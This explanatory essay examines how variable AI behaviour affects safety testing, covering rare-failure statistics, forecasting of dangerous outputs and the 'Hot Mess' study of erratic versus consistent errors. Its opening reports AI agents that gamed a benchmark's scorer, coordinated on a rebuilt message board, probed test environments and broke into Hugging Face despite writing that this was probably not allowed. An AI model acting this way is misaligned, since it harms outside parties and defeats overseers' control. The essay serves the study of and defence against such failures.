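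OpenAI let two people from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spend six days at the company examining the agents' behaviour (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood, reports that about 1,200 agents were involved. Within four hours, the agents had a way to cheat on every task in the test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept the cheats.

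The agents divided up the work, shared what they found and asked each other for help. OpenAI rebuilt the system that held their message board before it understood what the board was for, and the agents had another board running within days. Random token sampling may have affected which agent tried what, but it can't explain why so many different actions served the same goal.

The agents' goal was a good score. OpenAI says that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board. Most of the agents already had the hidden answer, which was easy to get by cheating. But some kept attacking Hugging Face for days because they had read a published description of the test, which said that the scorer also checked how an agent had found the answer. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so the break-in gained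 them nothing.

Under Yudkowsky's rule, observers cannot predict a capable player's moves but can predict the result. That fits this case only partly. An observer who knew that the agents were pursuing a high score could not have inferred that they would attack another company, and would have been wrong to expect the attack to raise the score. The agents were not superintelligent. They got in each other's way and sometimes adopted other agents' goals without questioning them. As Yudkowsky noted in his essay on uncontainability, a system that is less competent than people overall can still surprise them if it searches among possibilities that they find hard to explore.

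The rest of the incident resembles what Wiener described. In 1960 he warned that a machine trained on a war game might win "a nominal victory on points" while sacrificing everything its owners cared about. He also expected people to understand such a machine too late, as happened here. The agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July and Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect its own agents with it until 20 July.

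The behaviour was at least partly foreseeable, though. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping their test environments, and failed to act on others. OpenAI's account is consistent with this. One of its teams had seen an agent using the message board in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant this was. When OpenAI later reviewed the records of a training run that had contributed to the research model, it found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more common as training went on, and that training had rewarded them.

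Developers have also known for at least a decade that AI systems find unintended ways to score points. OpenAI recalls a program that was meant to win a boat race but instead kept circling to collect the same targets. An overseer who had put those signs together could have predicted that agents with impossible tasks, plenty of time and a habit of probing their surroundings would try to cheat, and might leave the test environment to do it, though nobody could have predicted that they would look for help at Hugging Face in particular.

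The evidence has limits. OpenAI chose the period that the outside investigators could examine, 7 to 13 July according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so the account of the months before comes from the company itself. Much of what is known about the agents' aims comes from the reasoning they wrote down as they worked, which may not be a complete record of what produced their actions. Still, the reasoning fits what they did. Several agents wrote that the attack was probably outside what they were allowed to do. An overseer reading this at the time could have known that something was wrong without being a better hacker than the agents. OpenAI says it is now putting much more computing power into monitoring such reasoning so it can step in sooner.

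## How does variable behaviour affect the testing and safety of AI systems?

Monitoring an agent's reasoning can stop a failure that has already begun, but developers would rather find it in testing, before anyone uses the system. That is harder when the system behaves differently from run to run, because passing a test once doesn't show that it will always behave well.

### What a thousand clean runs show

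Suppose a system has the same probability p of failing each time someone uses it, and each use is independent of the others. The chance of n uses without a failure is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a system fails in 0.3% of runs, the chance of 1,000 clean runs is 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. So after 1,000 clean runs, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 0.3%. But a rate of 0.3% would mean about 3,000 failures in a million uses. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but this test can't show it. The upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean runs, so it would take about three million clean runs to show, with the same confidence, that a system fails less than once in a million uses.

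The calculation also assumes that the test runs resemble real use. Running the same ten prompts a thousand times gives testers little information about how the system will respond to an eleventh. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) adds that each step an agent takes affects the next, and that testers who ignore this dependence can be too confident in their estimates.

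Variation also makes it harder to check that an update hasn't broken anything. Programmers normally rerun a set of tests after each change and expect the same results as before. If an agent passes a test 90% of the time, there is a 65% chance that it will fail at least one of ten runs (1 − 0.9¹⁰), even if nobody has changed anything. Testers therefore have to compare pass rates over many runs.

Average scores can hide variable behaviour. *AgentLens* (2026) reports a test in which the same coding agent, built on the model GLM-5.1, was run five times on 32 test cases. Its overall score barely changed between runs, with a standard deviation of less than one point out of 100. But it passed only 15 of the cases every time and failed one every time, while results on the other 16 varied. The researchers chose a mid-range model because it would show such variation, so the best models may vary less.

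### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict failures too rare to appear in a test. A prompt that gets a safe answer nearly every time may still have a small chance of getting a dangerous one. They call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. Developers can often calculate it for a particular answer from the model's token probabilities, without waiting for the model to write that answer.

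If users send n prompts with elicitation probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance of at least one dangerous answer is:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If 100,000 prompts each have a one in 100,000 chance of producing a dangerous answer, the chance that at least one of them does is about 63%. A model can therefore be likely to give somebody a dangerous answer even though no single prompt is likely to produce one.

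In practice, much of the risk comes from a few unusually effective prompts, and a larger sample usually contains a worse one. Jones and colleagues found that the worst prompt gets worse in a fairly regular way. If its elicitation probability is written as a power of ten, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks the exponent by about the same proportion. In this made-up example, the exponent shrinks by a third each time:

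| Number of prompts | Elicitation probability of the worst prompt | How the developer knows |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10⁻⁹ | Measured |
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | Measured |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ | Measured |
| 10,000 | 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or about 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or about 1.7% | Forecast |

The method fits a straight line to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test, after taking logarithms twice, and extends the line to larger numbers of prompts.

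Jones and colleagues tested this method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models and the base models behind them. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of sample sizes, 72% of the forecasts for the worst prompt were within that range. A forecast that is too low gives developers false confidence, and the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts.

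A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1% could mean anything from 0.1% to 10%. Such a forecast is still much more informative than a test with no failures. The method's main weakness is the assumption that future prompts will be like the tested ones. Attackers change their prompts when they see what works, and ordinary users find new uses for a model. The experiments also covered at most 500,000 prompts, while popular models handle billions.

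### What determinism does for a tester

An operator can make a model give the same answer to the same prompt every time by setting the temperature to zero and using batch-invariant software. Each prompt then produces a dangerous answer either every time or never. Rare failures are still possible, because nobody knows whether the next user will send a prompt that produces a dangerous answer.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, estimate how often a randomly chosen input will make a deterministic model produce a particular token, when the true probability is between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Finding a single case by trying random inputs could take a billion attempts. Their method instead samples many possible internal states of the model, keeps those closest to producing the token, varies them, and repeats. If about a tenth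 of the states are kept in each round, nine rounds correspond to a probability of one in a billion.

The tests covered only very small models, with one, two or four layers. The new method was usually more accurate than the best earlier one when errors in either direction were equally bad. The earlier method tended to overestimate, so it was the better choice when missing a real failure would be much worse than a false alarm.

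Determinism makes a failure much easier to study once someone has found it. If an agent deletes the wrong folder, an engineer who has the seed, the inputs and the recorded results from every tool can rerun the agent up to that moment, change one thing, and see whether it still deletes the folder. Without an exact replay, the engineer may not be able to tell whether a repair worked. If the agent makes this mistake once in a thousand runs, there is about a 90% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) that it won't make it in the next hundred, even if the repair did nothing.

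But a successful replay shows only that the repair works for that exact input, and the next user may word the same request slightly differently.

### How much the wording matters

A system working from the lengths of two rivers would answer consistently whether asked which was longer or which was shorter, but language models don't always do so. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) notes that even a minor rewording can change a number that a model gives or reverse its preference between two options. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) reviews earlier work, including a study in which extra spaces or polite phrases changed models' answers. In a separate study, even strong models did much worse with the least favourable wording of a request, and that wording was often hard to predict.

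Rewording a prompt can change a model's score substantially on open-ended tasks. *AlienBench* (2026) scores the novelty of what models invent. One model averaged 5.16 with the original prompt and between 5.27 and 7.97 with five rewordings. Each average came from only ten answers, so some of the spread may be due to chance.

Other results are more reassuring. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) used a model to reword 285 questions about difficult decisions, and kept the 262 rewordings that two other models accepted as natural and equivalent in meaning. None of the four models tested showed a statistically reliable change in how often it put the protected subject first.

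These findings are compatible because careful rewordings may leave a model's average behaviour unchanged while changing its answers to particular questions in both directions. Testers also learn little about the worst rewording from an average over natural ones. The worst wording matters most for safety because an attacker can keep trying different wordings until one works.

*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) tries to explain prompt sensitivity by treating the model as a mathematical function and estimating how much its output changes when the input changes slightly. This sensitivity is a property of the function, so it would remain even if every calculation were exactly repeatable. Testers therefore need to vary the wording of prompts as well as repeat the runs.

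### Consistent errors and erratic errors

Two systems can fail equally often, but one may make the same mistake every time while the other makes different mistakes on different runs. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured which kind of failure is more common in language models, and how the balance changes as tasks get longer and models get larger, in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They did the work in a research programme run by the AI company Anthropic.

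They used a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average result and the right one. Variance measures how widely individual results scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance / error

Suppose two models each write the same program many times, and ten automatic tests check each attempt. The consistent model always passes the same five tests and fails the other five. The erratic model has a 50% chance of passing each test on each attempt. Both fail half the tests on average.

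On the tests that the consistent model fails, its average result is 0, which is 1 away from a pass, so its bias² is 1². On the tests it passes, its bias² is 0, so its bias² averages 0.5 over all ten tests. Its results never vary, so its variance is 0. The erratic model's average result on every test is 0.5, which is 0.5 away from a pass, so its bias² is 0.5², or 0.25. Each of its individual results is 0 or 1, which is always 0.5 away from the average, so its variance is also 0.25.

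| | Consistent model | Erratic model |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bias² | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.25 |
| Error-incoherence | 0 | 0.5 |

The erratic model scores 0.5 rather than 1 because its average result also falls short of a pass. If it passed each test 90% of the time, its error would fall to 0.1 but its error-incoherence would rise to 0.9. So only a model that usually passes can score close to 1.

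Hägele and colleagues used this pass-or-fail version for programming tasks. For multiple-choice questions, they used a related formula based on the probabilities a model gives to the options.

### What the Hot Mess study found

The researchers ran the main experiments in summer 2025 on Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models, all recent at the time. The models answered difficult science questions (GPQA), general-knowledge questions (MMLU) and questions about their own attitudes to things like being shut down. They also fixed bugs in real software (SWE-bench). The researchers generally collected at least 30 answers per question. For the science and general-knowledge questions, they used ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt, with three random seeds for each set.

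Their most robust finding was that error-incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Longer reasoning usually means a harder question, so they also compared attempts at the same question, separating those with more reasoning than the median from those with less. The two groups were about equally accurate, but the errors in the longer attempts were less consistent.

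The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy general-knowledge questions. Their errors on the hardest questions tended to be less consistent, though this trend was noisy. In another experiment, the researchers trained small networks, with about 47,000 to 5 million weights, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance. The researchers interpret this to mean that the networks learned the right goal faster than they learned to pursue it reliably.

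Averaging E of o4-mini's answers to each science question divided the variance, the erratic part of the error, by about E and left the bias unchanged, as theory predicts. If the erratic model in the table averaged eight attempts, its variance would fall from 0.25 to about 0.03, and its error-incoherence from 0.5 to 0.11. Raising the limit on reasoning also made errors slightly more consistent for every model except Sonnet 4, but this had much less effect than natural differences in reasoning length.

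Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, causing a meltdown. They still worry about systems that consistently pursue a badly chosen goal because their training rewarded it.

### Objections to the study

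The post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the paper's measure of "incoherence" doesn't capture the word's everyday meaning. A broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent, while a superb model whose few errors were almost all random would count as highly incoherent, even though it could still pursue a harmful goal very effectively. The post also argues that in most of the experiments, larger models became more coherent or stayed the same. In the Gemma 3 family, error-incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest.

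In a reply to the post, the researchers agreed that the word "incoherence" had caused confusion and that some of their writing overstated what the results mean for superintelligence. *The Hot Mess of AI* uses "incoherence" in its abstract on the ICLR conference website, but "error-incoherence" in the revised paper. The revised blog post describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent.

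Changing the term does not settle what causes the pattern. A long chain of reasoning may make several answers look plausible where a short one supports only one or two. Errors would then vary more after longer reasoning because of the question, not because thinking for longer makes the model erratic. Comparing attempts at the same question doesn't rule this out.

Error-incoherence alone also can't distinguish between failures that need different remedies. Suppose someone tells an agent never to delete customer records, and three hours later it deletes some. It may have lost track of the instruction, deleted a folder without checking what it contained, or treated finishing the job as more important. An engineer could replay the run with the instruction repeated just before the deletion. If the agent then left the records alone, it had most likely lost track of the instruction in the original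 run.

The study also can provide little evidence about a model that behaves well during tests and pursues a different goal afterwards. Such a model would make few errors for the researchers to measure, and the errors it did make might be unrelated to its goal.

### Evidence from newer models

Later studies of newer models have found both kinds of error, though none of those described here measured error-incoherence. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on following paths through images and listing eight colours in order. Each model saw every image three times. When two runs both failed on the same image, they gave the same wrong sequence in 42% to 74% of cases, depending on the model. Random guesses would almost never match, because there are so many possible sequences.

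*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) also reports consistent errors. Every model tested tended to predict that scientific results would appear later than they did, with median errors ranging from four months to more than two years.

Erratic behaviour sometimes comes from the software around a model. In *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1 got all 25 items right in each of three attempts to extract facts from technical datasheets. Qwen3.6-27B got 23, 19 and 15. The paper traces this to a known problem with how the model's reasoning mode interacted with the program that ran it. With the reasoning mode off, Qwen got 25, 24 and 24.

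So capable models can be very steady on some tasks and repeat the same mistakes on others. The visual and forecasting tasks were much shorter than the work people give agents, so these results don't contradict the finding that errors become less consistent on long tasks. But they are evidence against the general claim that capable models fail mostly at random.

### Which kind of failure is more dangerous?

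Erratic failures are harder to find in advance than consistent ones. If an assistant deletes the wrong file once in a million requests, with no visible pattern, testers will probably miss it. A company that handles a million requests a day would lose about one file a day. Most such accidents would be small and unrelated, but a single one could be a disaster if the system controlled a power plant.

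Consistent failures are easier to reproduce, provided testers think of the situation that causes them. But failures that testers miss can do more damage when they are consistent, because every copy of the model makes the same mistake and a million copies can fail on the same day. An agent that consistently pursues a wrong goal may also keep trying when something blocks it. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents varied their methods but kept working towards a higher score.

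That case shows that an agent could act differently each time and still produce the same bad result, so variable actions are not evidence that it has no purpose and is therefore harmless. Hägele and colleagues measured variation in outcomes, such as which tests a program passed, so in principle their method would count such an agent's errors as bias. But they could use it only for tasks with a known right answer.

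The evidence doesn't justify worrying only about erratic accidents or only about AI systems that consistently pursue the wrong goal. Accidents do seem more likely to be erratic on long tasks, and developers are giving agents longer tasks. But consistently pursuing the wrong goal can do so much more harm that it deserves attention even if it is less common.

### Safeguards for each kind

Voting works well against erratic errors. If a model is right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question and its errors are independent, the majority of five answers is right 84% of the time, and the majority of eleven is right 92% of the time. But if the model makes the same mistake every time, voting can't correct it. Votes from different models help only if the models don't share the mistake. That is doubtful, because different models have given similar answers in other tests.

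Voting is also harder for an agent. Hägele and colleagues note that it may be impractical when actions are irreversible, because an agent can't send several versions of an email and then keep only one. An operator could instead have the model propose its next action several times and carry out only the most common proposal. This takes more computation, and it doesn't help if an earlier mistake affects all the proposals.

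Limiting an agent's permissions protects against both accidental and goal-directed failures. An agent that can read a database but not change it can't delete a record for either reason. Such a limit can work even if nobody can predict what the agent will try. But a capable agent with a consistent goal may look for a way around the limit, while an erratic one would find one only by chance.

Making actions reversible is most useful against accidents. An email program can wait 30 seconds before sending a message, and a file system can keep deleted files for a month. A single mistake then takes little time to fix. An agent with a wrong goal may repeat the action after someone reverses it, so the people in charge also need to find out why it acted and be able to stop it.

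Accidents and consistent wrong goals require different monitoring. A sudden departure from the agent's usual behaviour may reveal an accident in progress. If the agent is consistently pursuing a wrong goal, each action may look normal, and the problem may appear only when someone compares many runs or reads the agent's reasoning. Jones and colleagues also suggest using their method to track the highest elicitation probability during real use and forecast how much longer the system can run at low risk.

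If training rewards an agent for a high score regardless of how it gets the score, the goal is badly chosen and developers have to change what they reward. Averaging several answers would only make the agent pursue the score more reliably.

### Where unpredictability is useful

Most people who use an AI system for work want it to be more consistent than a person. People change about a fifth of their survey answers within two weeks, and organisations use checklists and second signatures partly to limit the effects of this inconsistency. A bank, for example, would not want a program that approved a loan application on Monday and refused the same application on Tuesday.

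*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats consistency as part of reliability. It divides consistency into three parts: whether repeated runs of an agent have the same outcome, take a similar route, and cost about the same. An agent that always reaches the right result may still be harder to audit if its route varies, because auditors have more kinds of behaviour to check.

Random variation can also help an attacker. If a model has a one in a thousand chance of giving a dangerous answer to a prompt, someone who sends that prompt 3,000 times has about a 95% chance of getting the answer at least once. If the model were deterministic, repeating the prompt wouldn't help, but the attacker could still try 3,000 different wordings.

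Variety still helps when someone can choose among several results, or when testers are looking for rare dangerous answers. Some jobs also require a program to be unpredictable to an opponent. A program that selects tax returns for inspection should not let taxpayers work out which returns it will choose, for the same reason that a good player of matching pennies mixes heads and tails at random. Even then, the tax office can keep the random seed and later show exactly how the program made each selection.
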